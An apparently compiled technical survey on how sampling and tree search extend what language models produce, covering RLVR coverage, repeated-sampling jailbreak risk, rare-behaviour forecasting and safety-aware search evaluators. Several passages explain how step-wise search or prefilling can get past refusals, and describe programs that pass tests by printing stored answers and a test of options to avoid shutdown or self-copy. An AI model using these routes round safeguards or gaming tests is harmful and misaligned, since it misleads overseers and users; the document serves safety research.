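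Some outputs have a probability of exactly zero because the sampling settings exclude them. Top-p sampling at 0.95 keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to 95%, and drops the rest. Top-k sampling at 20 keeps only the 20 most probable tokens. *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling* (2026) uses both and caps answers at 8,192 tokens. Yue and colleagues use top-p sampling at 0.95 with a temperature of 0.6, which shifts probability toward the likelier tokens.

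Temperature and top-p settings can remove options that aren't especially rare. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 90% and another 10%. Programs usually apply the temperature first, and a temperature of 0.6 lowers the second token to about 2.5%. The first token now exceeds 95%, so a top-p of 0.95 drops the second, and no number of samples will produce it.

The practical limit depends on the number of samples. If a correct answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000, 100 samples find it about 1% of the time and 50,000 samples find it over 99% of the time. Sampling alone can't distinguish a very small probability from zero. After 256 failures in a row, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as 1.2%, and after 16,384 it could be as high as 0.02%.

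### Ten improbable steps

Suppose a solution takes ten steps, and the model writes each correct step with probability 0.1. The whole solution then has probability 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. Best-of-N would need to sample about ten billion complete answers to find it, even with a perfect evaluator.

If a perfect evaluator checks each step before the search continues, the model can write 44 candidates for the first step, and at least one is right with a probability of 1 − 0.9^44, or 99.03%. The search keeps a right one, the model writes 44 candidates for the second step, and so on. All ten steps succeed with a probability of 0.9903^10, about 91%, after 440 samples of one step each. The same amount of text would make 44 complete answers, and the chance that any of them is the solution is about 1 in 230 million.

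The search can do better still by moving on as soon as it finds a right step. It then needs an average of 10 samples per step, or 100 in all. In general, if the right steps have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the average costs are:

- (1/p₁) × (1/p₂) × … × (1/pₙ) complete answers, when sampling whole answers
- 1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + … + 1/pₙ single steps, when searching step by step

The proposer still confines the search, but the limit depends on the least probable step rather than on the probability of the whole solution. If one step in a ten-step solution had a probability of one in a million, the search would need about a million samples, and if that probability were zero, the search would never finish.

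Botta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, prove a version of this result. Their model writes each digit as 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the only acceptable answer is a string of D zeros. On average, sampling whole strings takes D × 2^D calls to the model, while checking each digit as it is written takes 2D. For 20 digits, that is about 21 million calls compared with 40. They require the answer to have a nonzero probability under the model, so the search still cannot find an answer the model would never write.

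The step evaluator determines whether the text so far can still lead to an acceptable answer, which is usually much harder than judging whether the latest step contains a mistake. Even so, searching with this evaluator doesn't reproduce the model's own mix of acceptable answers. Suppose the answer has three binary digits and must contain at least one 0. Seven strings qualify, and the model on its own writes them equally often. With the step-by-step check, 110 appears a quarter of the time and each of the others an eighth of the time, because the evaluator rejects a 1 after 11, so the last digit must be 0.

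The model's step probabilities also depend on the text it is given, which a search can change. In their 2026 survey, Wei and colleagues describe searches that critique a failed attempt and have the model rewrite it. The model may then write a step it would almost never have written from the original prompt.

### What an imperfect step evaluator costs

An evaluator that sometimes rejects correct steps mostly slows the search. If it rejects half of them, the search needs twice as many samples. Accepting wrong steps is worse, because one wrong step can ruin the whole solution.

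In the ten-step example, suppose the evaluator accepts every right step and a certain share of the wrong ones, and the search takes the first step that passes. In the last column, the system also has an exact check of the finished answer, so it can start again after a failure.

| Wrong steps accepted | All ten steps right | Step samples per correct answer, with an exact final check |
|---|---|---|
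| None | 100% | 100 |
| 1% | 42% | 220 |
| 5% | 2.4% | 2,800 |
| 10% | 0.16% | 32,000 |
| 20% | 0.003% | 1.1 million |
| All | 1 in 10 billion | 100 billion |

Without a final check, a search using an evaluator that rejects 95% of wrong steps would return a wrong answer almost every time. With an exact final check, sampling without any step evaluator takes about 35 million times as much compute as a search using that same evaluator. A mediocre step evaluator can therefore be very useful when a problem has a reliable final test, though it can be nearly useless on long problems without one.

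Small errors in a step evaluator can add up to a large change in a long output, even if the evaluator never accepts a wrong step. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, in which the model writes a, b and c equally often and an acceptable text contains no c. The evaluator always rejects c, but it overrates texts that have just gained an a. If it overrates them by 10%, the system writes a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%, which is hard to notice in any single choice. Over 10,000 letters, this gives about 5,240 a's instead of 5,000, and chance alone rarely moves the count by more than 100. All of these texts are acceptable, but almost none has a typical mix of letters.

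Rohatgi and colleagues reduce this problem by letting the search back up. Their method, VGB, moves randomly through the tree, sometimes adding a step and sometimes deleting the last one, with odds based on the model's probabilities and the evaluator's scores. For example, if a bad step lowers the evaluator's score only after the next step is added, VGB can delete both, while a search that only moves forward has to keep them. The researchers prove that, for a broad class of evaluator errors, VGB's accuracy doesn't get worse as texts get longer.

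Real searches gain much less than the ten-step example suggests. Hou and colleagues found that ordinary Monte Carlo tree search produced about twice as many different responses as independent sampling with the same compute, but solved fewer problems. They counted a problem as solved if any response was correct, so the tree search fell short because its more varied responses less often included a correct one, not because it chose poorly among them.

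### How far repeated sampling reaches

For whole answers, researchers measure the practical limit by coverage, the share of problems for which at least one of N samples is correct. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) reported an early result on SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of software problems. The open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the problems with one sample and 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Coverage often rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of samples, and here it rose by an average of five percentage points with each doubling.

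If the model had a 15.9% chance of solving each problem on each sample, 20 samples would have solved 97% of them. Coverage rises more slowly because the problems differ in difficulty, and extra samples on the easy ones are wasted. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) shows that with enough very hard problems, the share left unsolved falls as a power of the number of samples, n^(−α). Halving that share then takes 2^(1/α) times as many samples, or 16 times as many if α is 0.25.

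The same paper allows for problems that can't be solved at any budget, but it is hard to tell how many there are. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that n samples per problem don't determine coverage at larger budgets, even with an unlimited supply of problems. Suppose a model gets one try at each problem and solves half. If it has an even chance on every problem, coverage will approach 100% as the budget grows, but if it always solves one half and never the other, coverage will stay at 50%.

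### Does reinforcement learning add new solutions?

This uncertainty is also behind a dispute about how reasoning models learn. Most are trained with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more probable. If RLVR only makes existing solutions more frequent, then the base model (the model before RLVR) could already produce everything that a search over the trained model could find.

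Yue and colleagues argue that it largely does. They compared trained models with their base models in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one sample, but the base models overtook them with many. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model of 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 samples. To check for lucky guesses, they read the base model's reasoning for its rarest successes on GSM8K and found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's reasoning, did raise the share of problems solved at least once well above the base model's.

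Wu and colleagues compared the models question by question. Their main example was ProRL, an unusually long form of this training that its developers argue can add new abilities. Usually given thousands of samples per question, the second version of ProRL's 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 48 questions that its base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model had solved, out of about 3,400. Some of these changes are due to chance, because a question that a model solves once in thousands of tries may go unsolved in another run. But chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses, so most of the imbalance is probably real.

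Their results also show that training can greatly improve a model without widening the range of problems it can solve. On a hard graph-colouring task, one attempt succeeded 12% of the time before training and 96% after it. With 2,048 attempts per question, both models solved every question. On a few other tasks, the trained model still solved more questions than the original at the largest number of attempts tested.

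Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, reply that a fall in total coverage can hide real gains. They followed problems that a 7-billion-parameter base model had failed in all 256 samples. Ordinary training made some of these solvable, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems. Some of the gains could be luck, because a model with a 0.2% chance of solving a problem fails 256 times in a row about 60% of the time. For stronger evidence, they trained the model only on problems it had just failed eight times out of eight, which makes the sampled wrong answers less probable and leaves more probability for other answers. Coverage at 256 samples rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks.

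The gains from the full method are small, however. It changed coverage at 256 samples by less than half a percentage point on three benchmarks and raised it from 53.3% to 63.3% on the AIME 2025 competition, a gain of three problems out of 30.

Outside help makes a bigger difference. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, note that a common training method scores each answer relative to the others in its group, so the model learns nothing when all of them fail. In each of three rounds, they gave the model a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near or beyond its limit, then continued reinforcement learning. Average coverage at 256 samples rose by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary training lowered it by 0.5. But the new ideas came at least partly from the teacher, which fits Yue and colleagues' finding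 about distillation. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) reports that adding easier problems, which the model sometimes solves, can also get learning started.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tested a case that resembles the ten-step example. Three small models learned two operations on strings of five digits: moving the first digit to the end, and adding three to the first digit. They performed each operation almost perfectly on its own. None of the models solved any of 150 problems that combined two to four operations, even with 64 samples per problem. Reinforcement learning did not help two of the models, but the third, Gemma-3-1B, then solved 48% of the problems with one sample each. Before this training, according to its logs, it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once, so its probability of combining the operations had been very small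 but not zero.

A search with a check on every step might have helped the other two models, but Qu didn't try one. It might not have worked, because the test of single operations specified which operation to perform, and in a search the model would have to propose the right one itself. Combining skills also won't supply one that is missing altogether. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on basic skills helped only a little with harder tasks that needed skills the training had left out.

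Where in an answer the narrowing happens also matters for tree search. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) studied this on Countdown, a number puzzle much like Game of 24. Training changed opening-step probabilities 11 to 16 times as much as later-step probabilities, and the model could still complete solutions that it no longer started. Methods aimed at the opening step, such as dividing attempts among different openings, recovered up to 38% of the solution coverage without lowering accuracy on a single attempt. A tree search could do the same by keeping several first steps in the search.

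*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) lists search, along with distillation and tools, among the ways to extend what a model can solve. A search can do this by finding a solution too rare for ordinary sampling. Training then makes that solution common, much as AlphaGo Zero's prior was trained on the results of its searches.

### AlphaProof's exact check

AlphaProof belongs in the last column of the table above because it combines a learned value estimate during the search with an exact check at the end. Lean also checks every step the network proposes, so an invalid step never stays in the proof. But a valid step may not help complete the proof, and Lean's check doesn't measure that, so the search relies on the value estimate to identify useful steps.

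At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest. DeepMind had trained the network on its own proofs, and for the hardest problems the system also generated many variants and trained on those before it found a proof. Some steps that were too improbable at first may have become common by the end, so the result doesn't clearly show that search can get more out of a fixed proposer.

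### Harmless steps and plans a model would refuse

The same arithmetic applies to a model's dispositions. A model might refuse to write a harmful plan on request but still write each step, because no single step looks harmful. If the evaluator scores only how well the plan works, a search could combine those steps into the full plan.

Suppose a harmful plan has ten steps, and safety training halves the probability of each one, from 0.1 to 0.05. The whole plan becomes about a thousand times rarer, but a step-by-step search with a perfect evaluator needs only twice as many samples, 200 instead of 100. Modest reductions in the probability of each step therefore protect well against sampling whole answers but poorly against search.

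The number of samples a search needs depends mainly on the step the model is least likely to write, so a firm refusal at one step hinders the search more than weaker reluctance at several. Suppose the purpose of a ten-step plan becomes obvious after seven steps, and the model writes each of the first seven with a probability of 0.1 and each of the last three with a probability of 0.001. The whole plan has a probability of 1 in 10 quadrillion, but a search that samples one step at a time needs only about 3,070 samples. If the model instead wrote just one of the last three steps with a probability of one in a billion, the search would need about a billion samples.

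Whether the model can recognise a harmful plan and stop depends on what its input includes. In most searches, the input is the whole text so far, so the model has a chance to recognise the plan. In some, the input is only the current state. The Game of 24 search, for example, can continue from the remaining numbers without showing the model how it got them. If a harmful plan were split up this way, the model might never recognise it.

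Nobody appears to have measured this effect in a tree search. Qu's experiment, which covers only operations on digits, shows that a model can master the parts of a task and still almost never produce the whole. Counts of harmful answers under repeated sampling don't measure the effect either, because they record how often the model writes a complete answer. A direct test would start with plans that a model refuses to write on request, and record the probability of each step given the steps before it. It would then compare a step-by-step search with best-of-N, using the same model and the same amount of compute. If the search completed many of the plans and best-of-N almost none, that would show that a search can get around refusals that hold when the model writes whole answers.

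## What does repeated sampling bring out of a safety-trained model?

When a safety-trained model refuses a harmful request, the refusal is one sample from all the answers it could have given, and the next sample may be different. If each answer is harmful with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of getting at least one harmful answer in N samples is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If the probability p of a harmful answer is 1 in 10,000 per sample, the chance of getting at least one is 0.01% for one sample, 9.5% for 1,000 and 63% for 10,000. A batch of 10,000 contains one harmful answer on average, but some batches contain two or three and others contain none, so the chance is below 100%.

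### Why the spread of p matters

The value of p differs from request to request. Two hypothetical models receive the same large set of harmful requests. Model A has a p of 0.2 for one request in 100 and zero for the rest. Model B has a p of 0.001 for every request. The table shows the share of requests that get at least one harmful answer.

| Samples per request | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
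| 1 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | over 99.9% |

Model A's average p is twice model B's, so it looks worse in a test with one sample per request. The average determines the total number of harmful answers, so with 100 requests and 1,000 samples of each, model A gives about 200 and model B about 100. But model A's harmful answers all come from the same few requests, and the number of different requests a persistent user can get answered depends on how p is spread across requests.

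Real models have a much wider spread. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) analyses attempts to get harmful answers to 159 prompts from several frontier models of the time. For each prompt, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with N, as the formula implies. Across the set, however, the share of prompts without a success usually shrinks only as a power of N, like the unsolved share of hard maths problems. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that this happens when the number of prompts with a p near zero follows a power law. One model, Llama 3 8B, had no such group of resistant prompts, and its success rate rose faster.

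A small test can therefore predict a larger one. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) estimate the spread of p and use it to derive the exponent α of the power law, N^(−α). If α is 0.3 and 60% of requests have had no harmful answer after 100 samples, 30% will still have had none after 1,000. From 100 attempts per request, the method predicted the success rate at 1,000 with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler baseline. Both papers use data from attacks that vary the prompt, so their p depends on the attack as well as the model.

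### Ten thousand samples per request

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five safety-trained open models 313 plainly worded harmful requests, unaltered. Each model answered each request once by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, and then 10,000 times by random sampling at a temperature of 1. A small language model trained as a judge scored how much each answer would help someone carry out the request. The study counted a score of 0.75 or more out of 1 as harmful.

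| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Even for Olmo, the number of affected requests rose from 1 to 56. The switch from greedy decoding to random sampling may explain part of the rise. But for every model, the share of affected requests kept growing with the number of samples, which the switch can't explain.

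The models' safety ranking also depends on the number of samples. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more after about 1,000 samples each. This would happen if fewer requests had a high chance of getting a harmful answer from Llama in a single sample, but more had a chance of around 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000.

Some harmful answers are far too rare to show up in 10,000 samples, so Angell and colleagues used a statistical method for rare events to estimate p, the probability of a harmful answer per sample. For one request, they estimated p at 1.4 in 10 million for Llama-3.1-8B and 5 in a trillion for Phi-4. At those rates, a 50% chance of getting at least one harmful answer would require about 5 million samples from Llama and 140 billion from Phi-4. However, among 25 ordinary rewordings of the same request, the highest p was about 1.5 in 1,000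 for both models. A tiny p for one wording is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe on the topic.

*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found a similar pattern with 100 samples per prompt. Every model it tested sometimes failed, although failure rates estimated from only a few samples were close to zero. For the 257 requests to which Olmo never gave a harmful answer, p could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that ordinary sampling usually can't show that an aligned model's p is above zero, because harmful answers are too rare.

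### How much of the rise is judge error?

The formula also applies to the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly flags 1 harmless answer in 10,000 would by itself mark 63% of requests as harmful, almost exactly Qwen's figure.

The requests and the judge both come from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. They validated the judge on 1,361 answers, each rated by five people. Its scores differed from the median ratings by an average of 0.084 on a scale from 0 to 1. Answers that people considered completely harmless got an average score of 0.035 from the judge, so at most 4.7% of them could have scored 0.75 or more. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) rechecked the larger judge whose scores were used to train this one. On 1,360 of the same answers, the larger judge agreed with people at a kappa of 0.81, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

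These results are good for a judge that scores one answer per request, but 1,361 answers are too few to measure very rare mistakes. A judge that scored all of them correctly could still have a true error rate of 1 in 450, and it would then wrongly flag practically every request within 10,000 samples. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the scores stay reliable under optimisation, and looking for the highest score among 10,000 answers is a mild form of optimisation.

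Olmo's low figure puts a tighter limit on the judge's error rate. The judge scored over 3 million of Olmo's answers, and only 17.9% of the requests had at least one flagged answer. If every flag was a mistake and the mistakes were spread evenly over the requests, the judge's error rate was about 1 in 50,000. At that rate, 17.9% of Llama-3.1-8B's requests would also have an answer flagged by mistake. For the total to reach 74.0%, the judge must have correctly flagged an answer to about 68% of the requests.

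This calculation assumes that the judge is equally reliable on both models' answers. It may be less reliable on Llama's if Olmo mostly refuses clearly while Llama more often rambles or partly complies. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes, but don't report having people check the flagged answers.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, did include a human check. They gave 50 harmful requests to an older model, Llama 2-7B, and sampled 100 answers to each at a common default temperature of 0.8. In their main test, with one answer per request, none of their three automatic methods had counted any harmful answers. With 100, the results were:

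| Method | Requests with at least one harmful answer |
|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 80% |
| Language model using Souly and colleagues' criteria | 50% |
| Informal human check | about 42% |

The phrase search counts any answer without a standard refusal, including incoherent text. The human check was one author's subjective judgement, but it agreed closely with the strictest automatic method. The choice of judge can double the result, but a large rise remains even under the strictest count.

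Some of the answers counted as "harmful" here are fairly mild. One answer that scored 0.75 in Angell and colleagues' study gives general steps for making a false passport after warning that this is illegal. Souly and colleagues chose requests that anyone with internet access could answer well in under an hour. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how firmly the models refuse than of how much damage their answers could do.

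### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

Angell and colleagues tested only single requests and small models that don't reason before answering. Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-3-7B are nearly the same size, but their figures differ by a factor of four, so size alone doesn't explain the results. Frontier models may refuse far more reliably, but we can't tell from these results by how much.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, studied Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5 models. They were interested in how high p gets across many different queries, since a developer may test 1,000 queries before releasing a model that will answer billions. If the queries have probabilities p₁ to pₙ and each gets one answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

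1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ).

The chance of getting at least one harmful response can be high even if each query is unlikely to produce one. If each of 500,000 queries independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful response, the chance of getting at least one is 99.3%.

The forecast extrapolates from the riskiest queries in the test. Suppose that one query in 100 has a p above 10^(−5), and one in 1,000 has a p above 10^(−4). Going from 100 queries to 1,000 then multiplies the size of the exponent by 0.8, from 5 to 4. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the size falls to 3.2 at 10,000 queries and 2.56 at 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 queries should therefore have a p of about 10^(−2.56), or 1 in 360.

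Jones and colleagues plot −log(−log p) against the logarithm of n for the ten riskiest test queries, fit a straight line and extend it. The method draws on extreme value theory, which shows that the largest values in many kinds of data follow one of three distributions. They assume that one of these, the Gumbel distribution, fits here, give informal reasons for the choice, and then test it.

In the main test, a language model wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The method used a small sample of these queries to predict the highest p in a much larger sample. When it forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of its predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over all settings, 72% were. The average error was a factor of about 50, compared with 250 for a baseline that fits a bell curve to all the test queries. The predictions that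 missed by more than a factor of ten must therefore have missed by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because a developer may rely on one when deciding to release a model.

Most of these tests calculated the probability of one fixed harmful sentence directly from the model's token probabilities. This avoids judge error, but it leaves out every other harmful answer. A smaller test sampled 100 or 500 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a certain keyword. The forecasts were off by an average factor of about 1.5. An answer with the keyword could still be a refusal or give instructions that don't work.

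Jones and colleagues also tested dispositions that don't depend on a harmful request. They wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that set a model up for a particular job, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions under each. One option in every question was to gain power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability that the model would choose that option were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline.

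All of these forecasts depend on later queries resembling the test queries. The longest extrapolate across three orders of magnitude in the number of queries, while going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would require six.

### Exposure and selection

Sampling shows what a policy can produce, but a search that draws many samples usually returns only one. Exposure means that a harmful answer appears among the candidates, and selection means that the evaluator picks it.

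Take best-of-N with 10,000 samples and a p of 1 in 10,000. The chance that at least one candidate is harmful is 63% with any evaluator. The chance that the system returns a harmful answer depends on how the evaluator scores harmful answers:

| How the evaluator scores harmful answers | Chance of returning one |
|---|---|
| Above all harmless answers | 63% |
| 100 times as common among top-scoring answers as among all answers | 1% |
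| No relation between score and harm | 0.01% |
| Below all harmless answers | practically zero |

If the scores are unrelated to harm, the best-scoring of 10,000 samples is no more likely to be harmful than a single sample. Real evaluators vary. A task checker may raise or lower the share of harmful answers among those that pass, and ranking may then make the remaining harmful ones more likely to win.

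Angell and colleagues' experiment belongs in the first row because a request counts if even one of its sampled answers is harmful. A user who keeps asking until the model complies belongs there too. Best-of-N with 10,000 samples from Llama-3.1-8B could therefore return a harmful answer to at most 74.0% of these requests, and with most evaluators the share would be lower. When every output goes straight to a user, as in Jones and colleagues' formula for many queries, there is no selection, so exposure alone determines the risk.

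This ceiling doesn't apply to tree search, because selection there also changes what the model writes next. If an evaluator keeps a rare opening that starts to comply and discards the refusals, every later sample continues from that opening. The search may need far fewer samples than you would expect from the complete answer's p, as in the earlier example of a ten-step harmful plan.

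## Do the evaluators in reasoning search judge safety or only success?

Whether a tree search keeps or discards a harmful opening depends on what its evaluator scores. In reasoning search, most evaluators score success, meaning a correct answer or a completed task. *STAIR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which adapts tree search for safety training, notes that rewards in reasoning search typically reflect correctness and helpfulness. *SAFFRON-1* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a matching gap in safety research, where most reward models score only complete responses and developers have largely reserved process reward models for reasoning tasks.

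### What each kind of evaluator scores

| Evaluator | What it scores | Can harm, deception or rule-breaking lower the score? |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Whether every step follows the rules of the formal language | No, unless it breaks those rules |
| Software tests | Whether the program gives the expected results on the test inputs | Only if a test covers it |
| Outcome reward model trained on correctness | How likely the final answer is to be correct | Only if it makes the answer look wrong |
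| Process reward model trained on mathematics | Whether a step is correct, or how likely it is to lead to a correct answer | Only if it makes the step look wrong or unpromising |
| Reward model trained on preferences | Which response the raters would prefer | Yes, if the raters took it into account |
| Language model with a prompt | Whatever the prompt asks about | Yes, if the prompt covers it and the model detects it |

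A formal proof can't do much harm, so it hardly matters that a proof checker doesn't check for it. It matters more with programs. A program could pass every test and still delete a user's files, or it could recognise the test inputs and print stored answers without solving the problem. A process reward model trained only on mathematics has a similar gap, because nothing in its training could teach it that a correct chemical calculation may be part of a harmful plan.

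Preference-trained reward models vary more because their scores depend on what the raters compared. Zhang and colleagues point out that detailed instructions for a harmful request can get a much higher helpfulness score than a refusal. A reward model trained on helpfulness alone would therefore favour the harmful answer, but training it on comparisons that also consider harm could lead it to favour the refusal.

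When the evaluator is a prompted language model, the prompt determines what it judges. In the Game of 24 search, GPT-4 judges only whether the remaining numbers can still make 24. The same model could score how harmful a step is if prompted to do so.

The 2026 survey by Wei and colleagues recommends evaluating a search with step scores for mathematics, test results for programming, a mix of step and outcome scores for answering questions from retrieved documents, and a composite of success, intermediate progress and cost for autonomous agents. None of these four evaluation methods includes a term for harm. This matters most for agents, whose actions can affect more than the text they write.

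If people can state a rule precisely, they can enforce it without an evaluator. Wei and colleagues describe CEDAR, a system that restricts a language-model agent to sequences of actions that a formal specification allows. A search restricted this way prunes forbidden branches, however high they score for success. But it is hard to write such a specification for deception, or for harm in general.

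### Why ignoring safety isn't neutral

An evaluator that ignores safety might seem to leave the share of unsafe answers unchanged. This is true only if safe and unsafe answers pass equally often. By Bayes' rule, the odds of unsafe to safe among the answers that pass are

(odds among the proposer's samples) × (pass rate of unsafe answers / pass rate of safe answers).

The first factor comes from the proposer and the second from the evaluator.

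Suppose a model is writing programs for a hard problem, and 1% of its samples use an illegitimate shortcut, such as printing stored answers to the tests. The shortcuts pass the tests 90% of the time, and the legitimate attempts pass 5% of the time. Keeping only the programs that pass multiplies the odds of a shortcut by 18, the ratio of the pass rates, from 1 to 99 to 18 to 99. Shortcuts therefore make up about 15% of the passing programs, even though the tests don't measure legitimacy.

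The harder the problem, the larger this effect becomes, because honest attempts pass less often while the shortcuts work as well as before:

| Pass rate of honest attempts | Shortcuts among passing answers |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8% |
| 5% | 15% |
| 0.5% | 65% |
| 0.05% | 95% |

If the system returns a random passing answer, a larger search budget doesn't change these shares, but it makes the system more likely to find a passing answer to return. In the 5% case, the user gets a passing shortcut 0.9% of the time with one sample and 14.6% of the time with 50.

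A tree search can apply the ratio at every step. Suppose lines of reasoning that contain a shortcut are 1.5 times as likely as honest ones to survive each round of pruning. After ten rounds, the odds that a surviving line contains a shortcut have grown by a factor of 1.5^10, or about 58, so if these lines started as 1% of the total, they now make up 37%. Small differences in survival compound here, as in Rohatgi and colleagues' example with letters.

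The ratio can also be below 1. If the unsafe answers were careless ones that passed only 1% of the time, selection would reduce their share from 1% to 0.2%. So an evaluator that ignores safety can make a system safer or less safe, depending on whether unsafe behaviour helps with the task.

Adding a check that catches 80% of the shortcuts that pass the tests lowers the shortcuts' pass rate from 90% to 18%, and their share of passing answers from 15% to 3.5%. That share is still higher than the proposer's original 1%. To get back to 1%, the check would have to catch about 94% of the shortcuts that pass the tests.

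Training for reasoning doesn't guarantee safe behaviour. Zhang and colleagues gave harmful requests from the XsTest benchmark to four reasoning models built on 8-billion-parameter Llama models. The reasoning models refused 26% to 34% of the requests, at least in part, whereas the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 88%. But we can't conclude from this comparison that evaluators focused on correctness caused the difference, because the models also differ in their training data and possibly in how much safety training they started with.

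### Ranking safe answers above unsafe ones

Adding a safety score to the score for success would not ensure that the search prefers safe answers. Search systems already combine several scores this way. AlphaLLM, which Wei and colleagues also describe, uses a weighted sum of a value estimate, a process reward and an outcome reward. In a sum, a gain on one score can make up for a loss on another. Let helpfulness, H, and safety, S, each range from −1 to 1. A detailed answer to a harmful request might get H = 1 and S = −1, while a refusal might get H = −1 and S = 1. Both add up to 0, so the combined score doesn't favor the refusal.

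Zhang and colleagues wanted every safe answer to outrank every unsafe one. They also wanted helpfulness to raise the score of a safe answer and lower the score of an unsafe one, since a harmful answer does more damage if it is useful. The simplest formula they found is

R = S × H + 2S.

The refusal now gets 1 and the detailed harmful answer −3. A safe and helpful answer gets 3, and an unsafe, unhelpful one gets −1.

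This guarantee applies to finished answers, but averaging can break it for the steps that lead to them. Suppose a request has both an innocent and a harmful reading. One step leads to safe, helpful answers 80% of the time and to detailed harmful ones 20% of the time. Its average score is 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.8. Another step always leads to a refusal, which scores 1. A standard Monte Carlo tree search would visit the first step more often, despite the harmful answers it can lead to.

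STAIR uses this reward mainly to produce training data. The model first learns from GPT-4o examples to write its reasoning in labelled steps. It then searches over its own reasoning, with four candidates per step. It also rates its final answers as safe or unsafe and from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, so the proposer and the evaluator are the same model. Training then makes the better-scoring of two sibling steps more probable and the other less probable. After three rounds of search and training, Zhang and colleagues trained a process reward model on comparisons from the search trees and used it to guide a search when the model answers questions.

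The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The safety score comes from Souly and colleagues' StrongREJECT benchmark, where 1 is the best score. It covers two kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request. The last column is the model's win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness.

| Stage | Safety score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.41 | 25.6% |
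| After learning to reason in steps | 0.65 | 31.2% |
| After one round of search and training | 0.70 | 34.5% |
| After two rounds | 0.80 | 36.2% |
| After three rounds | 0.88 | 38.7% |
| With beam search at answering time | 0.94 | over 41% |

Nearly half of the rise in the safety score came before any search, from GPT-4o's examples. The rounds of search and training added 0.23, and search at answering time added 0.06. This last step is the most relevant to what steers a search, because the policy stayed the same. It brought the model level with Claude 3.5, which scored 0.94 on the same test. Its gain was small partly because the policy already refused most of these requests.

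A model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score, so the rising win rate is important evidence that the trained model didn't just become more reluctant to answer. XsTest also includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, which would have tested this more directly, but the study used only the harmful ones.

The method needs a lot of computing during training. Each prompt gets a search budget of 200, and each round uses about 10,000 prompts, or around 2 million passes through the trees. When the model answers, a beam search that keeps two partial answers and tries four continuations of each takes about eight times as much computing as generating a single answer.

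### Scoring the safety of every next token

Qiu and colleagues used search only at answering time, as a defence against an attack called prefilling. The attacker forces the model's answer to begin with compliant words, such as the first step of a harmful plan, which the model then continues. In the main test, the attack succeeded on 89.7% of harmful prompts against an undefended Llama 3 8B. The evaluator in the search was Llama Guard 3 1B, a small model trained to classify responses as safe or unsafe.

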